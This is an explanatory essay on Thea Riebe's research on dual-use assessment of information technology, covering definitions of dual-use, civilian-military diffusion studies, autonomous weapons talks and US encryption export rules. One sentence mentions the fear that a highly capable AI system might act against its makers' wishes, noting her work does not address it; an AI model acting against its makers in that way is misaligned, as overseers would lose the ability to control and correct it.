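# Thea Riebe on dual-use assessment and arms control for AI

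## Who is Thea Riebe, and what does "dual-use" mean in this work?

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses or, in a wider sense, both helpful and harmful ones. A standard example is Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch's industrial process for making ammonia, which is the basis of most artificial fertiliser and also helped to build the explosives industry. Nuclear physics led to both power stations and the bomb. Thea Riebe, a researcher at the Technical University (TU) of Darmstadt in Germany, studies the same problem in information technology, including encryption, AI, autonomous weapons and software that searches social media for signs of a cyberattack. Most of this research is joint work, mainly with Christian Reuter, the professor who supervised Riebe's doctorate, and Stefka Schmid.

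### From peace studies to computer science

Riebe first trained in politics. She took a master's degree in international studies and peace and conflict studies at Frankfurt, Darmstadt and Lausanne, according to PEASEC (Science and Technology for Peace and Security), Reuter's research group in the Darmstadt computer science department. She joined the group in October 2017, the year it began, and until 2021 also worked for the University of Siegen on a project about how citizens and small firms cope with disasters.

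Researchers in Darmstadt had been working on the subject for decades by then. A disarmament initiative started at the university in 1979, during the dispute over medium-range missiles in Europe, and led in 1988 to the Interdisciplinary Working Group on Science, Technology and Security. Its German abbreviation, IANUS, is also the name of the Roman god with two faces. The group focused on the natural sciences, especially physics, and became a looser network of researchers in 2017. Reuter tells this history in the foreword to Riebe's dissertation, *Technology Assessment of Dual-Use ICTs* (2023), and adds that computer science still had too little research of this kind. Riebe had worked at IANUS as a student assistant to the philosopher Alfred Nordmann.

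Nordmann later became the second examiner of Riebe's dissertation, which she defended on 7 November 2022. PEASEC's announcement describes the thesis as joining security studies to the design of computer systems, though the degree is a doctorate in the natural sciences from a computer science department. Riebe has stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher. She now studies human agency in AI-based decision support, i.e. how much real say people keep when software advises them on security-critical decisions.

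### The question and the eight papers

In the dissertation, Riebe asks how to assess the dual-use risks of information and communication technology, and splits the question into monitoring, governance and design. Monitoring means tracking diffusion, the movement of knowledge, people or inventions between civilian and defence research. Under governance, Riebe examines how states regulate a technology when a measure that serves one kind of security damages another. For the design part, Riebe tries out Value Sensitive Design, a method for identifying the people a system affects, their values and where those values conflict, and for turning the findings into requirements.

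The evidence comes from eight papers. Two are about monitoring, one using LinkedIn job histories and the other using AI patents. Two are about governance, one covering autonomous weapons and the other American encryption rules. The remaining four are about designing one kind of system, which uses open source intelligence (OSINT), the collection and analysis of publicly available data, to warn of cyberattacks. Every paper has co-authors, and Riebe records who did what. Reuter advised on all eight. Schmid is the first author of the patent study and coded the data or documents for the patent, LinkedIn and autonomous weapons studies, while Riebe led the overall research design.

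The three-part division adapts Jonathan Tucker's 2012 scheme for emerging biological and chemical technologies, which was to monitor new technologies, assess their risks, then govern them. Riebe calls the whole process assessment, not just the middle step, because anyone who calls a technology dual-use has already assessed it, and choosing a rule or a design feature also requires judging risk. She adds design as a separate part, arguing that information systems change how people live and work. This includes people who have only a marginal role in Tucker's sequence. On this view, a developer who decides how much personal data a program collects is already assessing its dual-use risk.

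### Three definitions, and whose security they concern

Researchers disagree on what "dual-use" means. Riebe discusses a 2014 review in which Rath and colleagues counted five definitions, based on contrasts such as civilian and military, peaceful and non-peaceful, or legitimate and illegitimate purposes. She finds that they missed an important one, and works with three definitions she selected herself.

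The traditional definition of "dual-use" covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. It is the basis for export controls, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement among states that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. The aim is to protect the state from goods that could give a rival's armed forces an advantage or upset deterrence. Riebe links this to the "realist" school of international relations, which treats security as the military security of states in a world with no authority above them. AI and autonomous weapons come under this definition as possible threats to military stability.

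John Forge proposed the definition that Rath and colleagues left out. In his 2010 account, an item (knowledge, a technology or an object) is dual-use if there is a sufficiently high risk that someone can use it to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that someone can use it in an improvised weapon. In both cases, weapons development must not be the item's main or intended purpose. The clause on improvised weapons covers terrorists and other groups that have no army or arms industry. Riebe still classes Forge's definition as a national security one, though she observes that it draws attention away from the state as the only thing to protect. In *Creative Uses of IT*, a 2026 handbook chapter, Riebe, Schmid and Reuter say the definition's main gap is that it excludes technologies that can do harm without being part of a weapon.

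The life sciences produced a definition based on outcomes. New methods of gene editing and research on dangerous viruses set off a long debate in the field in the 2000s, and in 2007 an American advisory board on biosecurity described research that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops, animals or the environment. The World Health Organization built on that wording for its term "dual-use research of concern", which means research meant to bring a benefit but which someone could easily misapply to do harm. Riebe connects this definition's focus on people with "human security", Mary Kaldor's term for security that starts from individuals and does not assume that citizens are safe because their state is. Debates on ethical AI and on the mass analysis of social media fall under this approach.

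The definitions can diverge widely. Suppose, for example, that a relief organisation commissions an AI program that uses public pictures to find the name of a stranger in a photograph, so that families can trace missing relatives.

- Under the civilian-or-military definition the program is dual-use, since soldiers at a checkpoint could run the same search.
- Under Forge's definition it is not, so long as it remains a search tool. The answer changes once there is a serious risk that someone will build it into the targeting system of an armed drone.
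- Under the benefit-or-harm definition it is dual-use from the first day, because a stalker or a secret police force could misapply it with no change to the code.

An export official who thinks only of foreign armies would block the program's export but overlook its use by a stalker at home. Conversely, the civilian-or-military definition alone would count software that predicts when lorry engines need repair as dual-use, because armies run lorries too.

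Riebe pairs the civilian-or-military definition of dual-use with the part of the dissertation on monitoring, the weapons definition with the part on governance, and the benefit-or-harm definition with the part on design. The definitions don't always fit their parts well. The governance part covers encryption alongside autonomous weapons, but states control encryption as a good with civilian and military uses, and it is hardly a component of a weapon in Forge's sense.

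### Calling something a security matter

The question of whose security is at stake comes from critical security studies, which treats "security" as a contested idea and examines how people use it. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others used the term "securitization" for the act of declaring an issue a matter of security. This is a political act that changes how the public and the government see the issue, and it can justify means that ordinary politics would not allow. Buzan and colleagues regarded securitization as a failure of normal politics. Others in the field gave "security" a more hopeful meaning, freedom from fear, but Rita Floyd replied that without some limit everything could count as security.

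Applied to dual-use, the argument means that the label itself has consequences, such as allowing officials to restrict a technology. Dagmar Rychnovská, on whom Riebe draws, argues that the label also gives duties to scientists, developers and companies, making them "agents of security". This also applies to Riebe's own work, because an assessor who sorts technologies into dual-use and harmless ones takes part in the politics that critical security studies sets out to expose. Riebe responds by naming the party each definition is meant to protect, which at least leaves the choice open to dispute.

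### Is information technology too general to govern?

David Resnik, writing about the life sciences, pointed out that a definition of dual-use can be too wide or too narrow. If it is too wide, it includes harmless science and no longer helps anyone pick out the dangerous areas. If it is too narrow, scientists and policymakers overlook technologies outside it. The lorry software is an example of the first problem and the stalker of the second. Using several definitions together guards against gaps but makes it easier to include too much, because an item needs to meet only one of them. Riebe and colleagues take this approach in 2026, joining the three with an "or". They also tighten the benefit-or-harm definition by requiring that a technology be critical to security and that its misuse be able to cause significant harm. How much harm is significant remains a matter of judgement, as does Forge's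 "sufficiently high" risk.

Herbert Lin went further in a 2016 volume on the governance of dual-use technologies. He argued that information technology is not dual-use in the way that physics, chemistry and biology are, because communication and information serve every purpose. Controls on nuclear and biological materials depend on watching a limited set of dangerous things, so a similar regime for information technology is hard to imagine.

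Riebe concedes part of this. She calls equating information technology with weapons of mass destruction a common exaggeration, and the 2026 chapter notes that cyber weapons fall outside the American legal definition of such weapons, which covers toxic chemicals, disease organisms and radiation. But she argues that the risks of information technology need to be judged case by case, because an innovation's effect depends on its features and on where people use it. Malicious software, for example, resembles a biological weapon in that it is hard to trace to its author, attractive to weaker parties and partly unpredictable in the damage it does. A survey by Shannon Oltmann provides a little evidence that the question comes up in practice. In it, 11% of senior editors at engineering and technology journals said they had had to consider dual-use issues, though Riebe notes that it is unclear how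 much of computer science the engineering and technology category includes.

The reply is effective against the claim that dual-use is the wrong category for information technology. It is less effective against Lin's doubt about control, because judging each case separately shows which programs are dangerous but does not stop them from spreading. When discussing encryption, Riebe acknowledges that export control has limits once a technology is in everyday use.

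### Judging a technology before its effects are known

Riebe judges individual cases using technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects on society to inform policy, public debate and design. The United States Congress had an office for it from 1972 until funding cuts closed it in 1995, and several parliaments have one today. Armin Grunwald, a leading theorist of the field, sorts effects by whether they are intended, desired and expected, and by whether they are main effects or side effects. Dual-use is among the unintended side effects. A system can work exactly as its makers planned and still do harm when other people use it, so assessors have to imagine those users because a search for faults will not reveal the danger.

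Under the precautionary principle, assessors should take protective measures when a decision could do grave harm, even if science has not yet settled cause and effect. The philosopher Hans Jonas formulated it as a rule that when an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario compete, the pessimistic one should guide the decision. He had in mind lasting damage to nature and to future generations. The rule is harder to apply to dual-use research because a pessimistic scenario is nearly always available, and Riebe holds that societies need the benefits of dual-use innovations too much to simply ban them. In her work, precaution is therefore more a duty to look for harmful uses early and design against them than a reason to stop research.

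In 1980, David Collingridge described a difficulty with assessing technologies early. While a technology is young, its makers can change it easily, but nobody can yet see what needs changing. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and change has become slow and expensive. Riebe does not claim to solve this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma. The 2026 chapter adopts Tucker's advice to repeat the assessment throughout development and to match the measure to the stage, with education and awareness-raising for early research and export controls for finished products. Nordmann doubts that assessors should be looking for the right moment at all. He proposes studying the hopes and visions that people attach to a technology, which can be examined long before its effects appear. Riebe takes up this idea too, notably for autonomous weapons,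 where governments already disagree about the future relation between soldier and machine. She also admits that no method can assess risks that nobody can think of.

Riebe studies AI as a part of weapons, a means of surveillance and software that supports human decisions. Her interest in human control concerns the people who operate these systems or live with their effects. Neither PEASEC's list of her publications, as of July 2026, nor the earlier list in her dissertation includes a title on loss of control over advanced AI, the fear that a highly capable system might act against its makers' wishes. The closest titles are about human control of autonomous weapons.

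## How much does AI move between civilian and military research?

Governing a dual-use technology requires knowing whether and how it moves between civilian and military work. Riebe, Stefka Schmid and Reuter have tried to measure this movement twice, first by following people's careers and then by following patents, and both times they reported little of it. However, their data end in 2018 and 2019. Armed forces have since started buying AI models from commercial developers, a kind of transfer that neither method would detect.

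### Careers in the German arms industry

Engineers know many things that never appear in patents, and they take this knowledge with them when they change jobs. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2020), in *Measuring Spillover Effects from Defense to Civilian Sectors*, therefore used LinkedIn job histories to look for knowledge moving out of the arms industry. They expected to find little, because many scholars think that the defence sector shares little of its knowledge. Its customers are governments with their own requirements, its products stay in use for decades, and secrecy and special accounting rules separate it from other industries.

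They support this expectation with a quotation from Jon Schmid's *The Diffusion of Military Technology* (2017). The quoted sentence summarizes the prevailing view, but the rest of the article presents evidence against it. Schmid compared patents and, after controlling for other factors, found no significant difference between the rates at which military and civilian technologies diffuse.

For the LinkedIn study, the researchers searched for people in Germany who worked or had worked for Rheinmetall, Krauss-Maffei Wegmann or Hensoldt, three large arms companies. They coded the first 513 of about 1,100 results by hand. They counted jobs held between January 2009 and March 2019, leaving out internships and jobs that lasted six months or less. They also left out people who finished their education after 2016, so that everyone in the sample had time to change jobs. This gave them 1,926 positions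 at 113 companies. They did not select for AI or for research, so the results describe arms company staff in general.

They classed each employer as civilian or defence using the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) list of the world's 100 largest arms producers. A company counted as defence if arms made up more than half of its sales, or if it sold more than $840 million of arms a year, which was enough to make the list. When they couldn't find figures, they judged by the company's products, partners and declared industries. The $840 million rule counts some companies as defence even though most of their business is civilian. Airbus, for example, is a defence company in the later patent study, which uses the same rule. A designer of airliner cabins who moved from Airbus to Rheinmetall would therefore not count as having changed sector.

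Each person then gets a score, *v*, the number of their defence jobs divided by the number of all their jobs. For example, an invented engineer works for a maker of car parts, then Rheinmetall, then Krauss-Maffei Wegmann, then a company that makes medical scanners. Two of her four jobs are in defence, so *v* = 2/4 = 0.5, which puts her in the "mostly defence" group, which starts at 0.5. If the scanner company promotes her and she lists the new post as a separate position, *v* falls to 2/5 = 0.4 and she joins the "mostly civilian" group without having changed employer. The score doesn't depend on how many years she spent in each job, or whether she went from civilian work to defence or the other way round.

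Of the 513 people, 257 had worked only for defence companies (*v* = 1), and the other 256 had an average *v* of 0.49. Riebe and colleagues report an average of 3.24 job changes for people with only defence jobs, 4.02 for those with mostly defence jobs and 4.61 for those with mostly civilian jobs, and the differences are statistically significant. These figures are probably numbers of jobs, not changes, because the paper's average number of changes for the whole sample, 3.75, equals 1,926 jobs divided by 513 people. Riebe and colleagues conclude that defence staff change jobs less often and that there is little evidence of spillover from defence to civilian industry.

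The way the researchers formed the groups could produce this pattern by itself. They found people through their defence jobs, so everyone in the sample had at least one. Someone with a single job is therefore always in the defence-only group. A person needs at least two jobs to have a mixed career with a score of 0.5 or more, and at least three to score below 0.5. The average number of jobs would tend to rise from group to group even if people in both industries changed jobs equally often.

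The 256 mixed careers are better evidence of diffusion, since each of these people must have moved between the sectors at least once. If half of a company's staff have done so within about ten years, its industry does not look very closed. But it is hard to say whether half is a lot, because the researchers do not report a comparable figure for their control group of 62 people from civilian companies.

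The researchers also left the direction of the moves for future work. At the time of the search, 69% of the sample gave their industry as "Defense and Space", but 50% had worked only for defence companies. This suggests that many people with mixed careers had moved into the arms industry, the opposite direction to the spillover in the paper's title.

Even a clear count of job moves would be indirect evidence of knowledge transfer. A LinkedIn profile does not show when someone learned a skill or whether their next employer had any use for it. Riebe and colleagues say they could not measure how much knowledge moved with each person. A former weapons engineer may also be bound to secrecy.

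### Citations between AI and weapons patents

In the second study, *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* (2022), Schmid, Riebe and Reuter focused on AI specifically and looked at which patents cite which. A patent has to set out what is new about an invention, so it cites earlier patents on related ones. Suppose a software company patents a neural network that recognises vehicles, and a maker of gun sights later patents a sight that uses the network and cites the first patent. In a citation network, where the points are classes of patent and the lines are citations, that citation adds a line between AI and weapons. Many such lines would suggest that weapons makers were building on AI research.

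The researchers searched the European database Espacenet for patents from EU countries dated between 1 January 2008 and 1 June 2018. They identified AI patents by the class G06N, which covers computing based on special models such as neural networks, and weapons patents by the classes F41 (weapons) and F42 (ammunition and blasting). They found 5,365 patents, but only 724 cited other patents. Those 724 made 2,438 citations, of which 1,890 came from weapons patents, 524 from AI patents and 24 from patents of unknown origin.

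None of the citations linked the AI class with the weapons classes. Weapons patents mostly cited other weapons patents, and the largest group of their citations (23.6%) was between patents in a single ammunition subclass.

An arms company can also hold patents outside the weapons classes, so Schmid and colleagues made a second network of companies. Using the German patents, they linked two companies if one had cited a patent of the other, and classified the companies by the SIPRI rules from the LinkedIn study. The table below groups the 804 links by the direction in which knowledge moved. If an arms maker cites a software company, for example, the link runs from civilian to defence.

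| | Civilian to civilian | Civilian to defence | Defence to civilian | Defence to defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI patents | 93 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Weapons patents | 72 | 0 | 101 | 522 |

Schmid and colleagues overstate the separation when they describe "almost no diffusion" between civilian and military companies, since 116 of the 804 links, or about one in seven, cross between the sectors. The share is about the same for AI patents alone (15 of 109). Twelve of those 15 links run from civilian companies to defence companies, the direction that matters most for military AI, but Schmid and colleagues discuss only the other three. Still, twelve links in ten years is few, and the arms makers relied heavily on their own work, with Rheinmetall alone citing 231 of its own patents.

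The LinkedIn paper compares its results with older patent research, which mostly followed knowledge in the other direction, from military to civilian use. Acosta, Coronado and Marin (2011), in *Potential Dual-Use of Military Technology*, tracked later citations of 582 military patents. The LinkedIn paper takes from this work a figure of 16.8% for the share of citations to German military patents that came from civilian classes, and treats it as a sign of low diffusion. The figure is little evidence about AI, where the usual claim is that civilian companies lead and the military follows.

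*Civil-Military Patents and Technological Knowledge Flows into the Leading Defense Firms* (Acosta, Coronado and colleagues, 2020), a later study by some of the same economists, gives a reason to doubt that weapons classes would catch much military AI. It sorts 106,181 patent applications that the world's largest arms companies made between 2002 and 2011. By class, 93.7% were purely civilian and 2.3% purely military. This is partly because the companies include General Electric and Hewlett Packard, which sell many things besides arms. But it also means that arms companies file most of their inventions outside the weapons classes. If one of them patented target recognition software under G06N, it would count as civilian AI in the class network.

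G06N is a narrow choice. An earlier study of drones by Kim, Lee and Sohn, which Schmid and colleagues say they built on, used all of G06, the much broader computing class that includes G06N. Schmid and colleagues also cite a 2019 study of drones by François-Xavier Meunier and Renaud Bellais for the view that such innovations often come from the private sector and have high dual-use potential. Starting from a product may also be the better approach for AI. A drone combines cameras, radio links, batteries and navigation software, so a researcher who traces each part to its origin could find civilian contributions that a comparison of two patent classes would miss.

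Schmid and colleagues found that, up to mid-2018, European weapons patents did not cite patents from one AI class. They say this contradicts scholars who think AI passes easily from civilian to military industry because it is intangible. Their finding is narrower than this claim, and missing citations are weak evidence that no transfer took place, since an engineer can use a published method without patenting the result.

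### Civilian and military projects at one institute

Because diffusion can happen without patents, Schmid and colleagues also read 13 documents from the Fraunhofer Institute of Optronics, System Technologies and Image Exploitation (IOSB). The institute works for civilian clients and is also one of Germany's main centres of military research. Seven documents are about military work, such as camouflage and surveillance with swarms of drones, and six are about civilian work, such as automated driving and assistance for surgeons. The documents include scientific papers, web pages and product flyers.

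The researchers compared the documents with the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group published in 2019. Under these guidelines, AI should be lawful, ethical and technically robust. The values listed include accuracy, safety, privacy, human oversight and explainability, meaning that people can understand how a system reached its result. The researchers coded passages that reflected such values and counted related word stems.

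Robustness came up 13 times in the military documents and once in the civilian ones, while accuracy came up 50 times in the military documents and 25 times in the civilian ones. Explainability was far more common in the civilian documents (76 mentions against 7), as was assistance to people (601 against 76). Safety and security came up about equally often (32 times in the military documents and 29 in the civilian ones). Schmid and colleagues suggest that mistakes have worse consequences in war, for example when a system takes civilian infrastructure for a military base, and that a wider range of users has to understand civilian systems. They recommend adapting the guidelines to different sectors, which the EU had already suggested. They also criticise the guidelines for leaving out the ties between civilian and defence companies.

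The authors say that the sample is not representative, and there are other reasons for caution. The counts are not adjusted for document length. Two of the six civilian documents describe systems for assisting surgeons, so "assistance" is bound to come up often whatever values their authors hold. Some of the coding is also doubtful. As an example of explainability, the paper quotes a passage on automated driving that praises the "expressiveness" of a method for planning a vehicle's path. In that context, the word normally refers to the range of paths the method can represent, not to whether people can understand the method. The paper also uses this driving document as an example of robustness in military applications, although its own document list marks it as civilian.

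A difference in vocabulary does not show whether any AI moved between the projects, either. To find that out, the researchers would have had to follow a particular algorithm, data set or group of staff from one project to another. Fraunhofer IOSB would be a good place to try, since it does both civilian and military research. It would be harder at a university with a civil clause, which is a commitment to purely civilian or peaceful research. Such a clause rests on the assumption that people can tell civilian from military research.

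### Buying AI instead of inventing it

Schmid and colleagues acknowledge several ways AI could reach the military without appearing in their data. A patent can be secret, and companies sometimes keep inventions as trade secrets instead of patenting them. European patent law also excludes mathematical methods as such and requires an invention to have a "technical character", so some AI research is never patented.

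Patent data also lags behind research. Patent offices normally publish an application about 18 months after the first filing, and a patent that builds on it appears even later. A search that ends in June 2018 therefore mostly reflects research from 2016 or earlier, well before companies sold general-purpose language models.

The last gap they mention has become the most important. They note that a company can use machine learning as a service instead of developing its own. Armed forces can do the same. In July 2025 the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop uses of their AI for national security. All four companies also sell their models to civilians. When an army pays for access to a language model, it has no invention to patent, its officers can use the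 model to summarise reports without citing anyone, and no developer has to move to an arms company. A study of patents, citations or job histories would therefore miss the transfer.

*Ethical prompting* (2025), a paper on dual-use AI systems, gives a more general argument for expecting this. Older dual-use technologies were separate products, whereas people can reprogram an AI model for a new purpose almost at once. The face search program from the previous section is an example. This argument is about what is possible, though, not how often armed forces do it.

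The evidence from Germany is more mixed. A 2026 paper on defence investment and the AI race, from the British think tank Chatham House, includes a photograph of AI strike drones displayed at a German armed forces innovation centre that February. The German company Helsing, which makes the drones, was founded in 2021, too late to appear in either of the Darmstadt data sets. The drones show that German-made weapons now use AI, but Helsing is a defence company, so they are not an example of the military buying a civilian product.

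Acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering, reports that military procurement still favours established suppliers. Start-ups and smaller firms from the civilian sector get to test their products late and face demanding compliance rules. These obstacles could help explain why the German patent network showed so few links from civilian to defence companies.

The American contracts contradict the broader conclusion that civilian AI seldom reaches the military, but not the patent study's finding, which concerns citations between European patents up to 2018. It remains unclear how much the armed forces use the models they have paid for, and whether any end up in weapons.

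To trace this route, assessors would need procurement records, cloud contracts and software licences, and governments keep many of these secret. Schmid and colleagues advise looking beyond patents, at transfers among businesses and research bodies. They mention TIM Dual-use, an EU-supported tool that maps dual-use research from scientific abstracts, patents and descriptions of EU projects. It covers more research than a patent search, but it would not show a defence ministry's subscription to a commercial model.

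## What can arms control and export control achieve?

Governments have two main legal tools against dual-use technology that they consider dangerous. Arms control is an agreement between states to limit or give up certain weapons. Export control requires companies to get a licence from their government before they send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. Riebe has studied a case of each. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for over a decade without agreeing on binding rules. The United States has restricted exports of encryption since the Cold War but has repeatedly relaxed the rules.

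### What diplomats mean by human control

The main forum for discussing autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its expert group discusses lethal autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack human targets without further human intervention. Campaigners and some governments want a rule requiring "meaningful human control", under which people would keep more than formal control over the use of force.

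Participants in this debate often describe an operator's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding and attacking a target. A person in the loop has to approve each attack. A person on the loop supervises a weapon that attacks by itself and can stop it. If people are out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active. Being in the loop is not enough for meaningful control, because an operator who has two seconds to approve a strike and sees nothing but the computer's recommendation has only formal control.

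In a 2020 study, Riebe, Schmid and Reuter examined how participants in the CCW talks understood control. They selected 43 documents (the dissertation also gives the number as 42) connected with the expert group's meetings in April and August 2018. These included working papers, statements by governments and campaign groups, and texts from military suppliers and whistleblowers. They labelled passages by theme and counted the labels. For example, they labelled passages that describe technology as a being with intentions, such as one in a paper from Estonia and Finland about a hypothetical system that decides its own ultimate goals.

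The researchers placed 1,176 passages on a scale from treating the machine as an independent actor to meaningful human control. About 49% put humans above the machine, 27% treated technology as independent or as a driving force, and the rest described a more equal interaction. (The reported figure for this last group is also 27%, which would bring the total to 103%.) The researchers conclude that human superiority is the dominant view in the forum. But the percentages are shares of passages rather than of governments, so longer papers have more influence on them. The researchers also chose the documents partly to reflect which participants dominated the debate, and they warn against treating the frequencies as exact.

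A passage that puts humans in charge does not amount to support for a treaty. Explicit references to meaningful human control were rare and came mostly from campaign groups, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and states that wanted a ban, such as Pakistan and Brazil. Estonia called "control" and "judgment" flexible terms. The US delegation pointed out that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still approve its recommended strikes by reflex. This is a good objection to a rule that only requires a person to press a button, but it could equally be a reason to define control more strictly.

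### Choosing a target and recognising one

Many participants wanted to regulate a weapon's "critical functions", usually selecting and attacking targets, instead of defining autonomy in general. Of the 168 passages about autonomy, 56 referred to these functions. But it is hard to say where selection begins. The ICRC's definition of "select" includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. Other participants treated identification as an earlier step, which a machine may perform if a human then authorises the attack.

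The difference matters for any rule that a human must select the target. One munition described in the talks scans an area 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors. If it detects a target, its warhead activates. Otherwise, the munition destroys itself. Recognising the target and choosing to attack it are therefore the same event. Even when an operator makes the final choice, software may have done much of the selecting. If a program examines 10,000 vehicles and shows the operator three, the operator can choose only among those three.

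Riebe and her co-authors also identified 23 values that participants wanted weapons to have. The most frequent were time (77 passages), predictability (74) and reliability (70). They argue that these support human control, as do accountability, explainability and the ability to intervene. Efficiency and precision are less clearly related to it. Armed forces want automation partly because machines react quickly, but an operator needs time to understand a situation and stop an attack, and a weapon that waits for its operator reacts more slowly.

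Precision is a harder case because a precise weapon may spare civilians. Mary Cummings, an engineer whose work the study discusses, argues that a system that chooses targets more precisely than stressed human commanders could comply better with the laws of war. Opponents reply that only a person can take moral responsibility for killing. The two sides disagree about what human control is for. A sufficiently accurate machine would weaken the case for human control if that control exists to prevent mistakes, but it would not affect the argument from responsibility.

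The study's statistical evidence for a conflict between values is weak. The researchers divided the documents into 230 pieces and used the text-mining package *tm* to find words that occur together. They describe the resulting figures, such as 78% for predictability and reliability, as shares of a word's occurrences. But the package's standard function calculates correlations, so 78% probably means a correlation of 0.78. A correlation also doesn't show whether a speaker thinks two values support each other. "Precision" is associated with "efficiency" (53%), but also with "cruel" and "Afghanistan" (48% each), perhaps because critics mentioned precision when discussing past wars.

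The researchers recommend designing weapons so that identifying a target never triggers an attack automatically and operators have to answer yes or no. They hope active confirmation will reduce automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily. This alone would not meet the American objection, since people can press "yes" by reflex. The operator would also need time, information about how the system found the target, and a realistic chance to refuse.

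### Human control in arms marketing

Arms companies also influence what people expect human control to look like. Riebe, Anja-Liisa Gonsior, Lilian Reichert and Reuter studied the marketing of twenty defence firms in *Envisioning Human-Machine Interaction in Future Warfare* (2025). PEASEC lists three narratives from the study: autonomy as a military advantage, the role of humans in future warfare, and "human-machine teaming", in which soldier and machine work as partners. The researchers argue that firms adapt these narratives because they anticipate new norms on human control. They conclude that, without specifications and verification mechanisms, nothing indicates that this control will be meaningful.

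Marketing is poor evidence of how a company's weapons work, though it is good evidence of the image the company wants to present. A firm could leave a strict control procedure out of its brochure, or advertise one that soldiers can switch off. The researchers allow for this by concluding only that evidence is missing, without accusing the firms of building uncontrolled weapons.

Verification would be difficult even with a treaty. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may run different software, and an update could quickly remove the need for human approval. Inspectors would need access to code, tests or records of attacks, which armed forces have strong reasons to keep secret.

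### The 2026 review conference

The CCW talks had still produced no binding rules on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva that November, with 128 countries taking part. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the campaign's own count of the states in favour. The same week, the ICRC urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act to preserve "meaningful human control", a phrase most governments had avoided in 2018.

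The CCW works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text became weaker during the final night. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

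Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames Russia and the United States for the weaker agreement. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes it to opposition from large arms producers, including both countries, and reports that the agreement leaves open whether future measures will be binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names only Russia as blocking formal negotiations, and reports that talks will continue until 2028. States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions, but it would not bind arms producers that did not join.

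### American encryption policy, 1990 to 2021

Unlike autonomous weapons, encryption is already subject to export controls. In a 2022 study, Riebe, Philipp Kühn, Philipp Imperatori and Reuter compared American export rules with American surveillance over three periods. They asked why the government relaxed controls on encryption for mass communication from 2000 while its intelligence agencies were targeting similar services.

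The rules depended heavily on key length. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are therefore 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) times as many 80-bit keys as 56-bit keys, and trying keys one by one until one works takes that many times as long on average, if each attempt takes equally long.

**1990 to 2001.** At first, the State Department controlled encryption as a munition. As companies began to do business on the internet, the government looked for a way to allow strong encryption without losing access to messages. It chose key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the key. In 1993 the White House announced the Clipper Chip, a telephone encryption device that used an 80-bit cipher from the National Security Agency (NSA).

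Each chip had its own key, and government agencies kept the information needed to reconstruct it. During a call, the chip also transmitted a data field containing its serial number and an encrypted copy of that call's key. Police with a court order could use the serial number to obtain the chip's key, use that to recover the call's key, and then decrypt the conversation. The plan had failed by the end of 1995. Only about 10,000 to 15,000 devices were sold, most of them to the government. Critics saw the key collection as a step towards general surveillance. Users could also easily defeat the chip by encrypting a message with another program before the chip encrypted it again.

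In 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Control List, the American list of dual-use goods. The government then raised the key-length limits, and in 2000 it began allowing companies to export mass-market products with keys of any length, usually after a technical review.

**2001 to 2013.** After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave security agencies wider powers. Meanwhile, new social media companies were collecting messages and personal data from users around the world. A 2010 reform replaced many technical reviews with registration and annual reports. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed BULLRUN, a secret NSA programme to break or weaken encryption. The agency had influenced technical standards, used supercomputers and worked with companies, and spent about $250 million a year on inserting weaknesses into commercial products.

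**2013 to 2021.** The revelations led companies to adopt more end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company carrying a message from reading it. This made surveillance more expensive. In 2020 members of Congress proposed the EARN IT Act and the Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act, which critics feared would weaken or outlaw such encryption. Neither passed in that Congress. The study describes them as enacted laws in one passage but correctly as bills in a later one.

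The study also contradicts itself, or the regulations, on several basic facts:

| | In the 2022 study | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| Key length of DES, the American encryption standard of the 1970s | 40 bits | 56 bits |
| Longest key with routine export approval in 1992 | 56 bits | 40 bits |
| Symmetric key length above which the Commerce Control List applies | 56 bits in one passage, 128 bits "or more" in others | 56 bits |
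| Year civilian encryption left the munitions list | 1994 in the introduction, 1996 in the results | 1996 |

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to lock and unlock a message. The study correctly gives the limit for RSA, a common asymmetric method with separate keys for the two steps, as 512 bits. These thresholds now determine which products the rules cover, not which ones companies may sell. A modern messaging app uses keys of 128 bits or more, but its maker can usually export it without an individual licence under the mass-market exemption.

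### Did looser export rules help surveillance?

The researchers argue that the exemptions for mass communication helped American platforms to spread, which in turn helped the intelligence agencies. Before 2013 most of these platforms did not use end-to-end encryption, so the companies could read their users' messages and hand them over. Legal scholars call them "surveillance intermediaries", because a government has to go through them to reach people's data. The NSA's PRISM programme, for example, obtained data from Google, Microsoft, Apple and Facebook. On this account, relaxed export rules were compatible with mass surveillance, because the state no longer needed to keep strong encryption from foreigners who gave their messages to American companies anyway.

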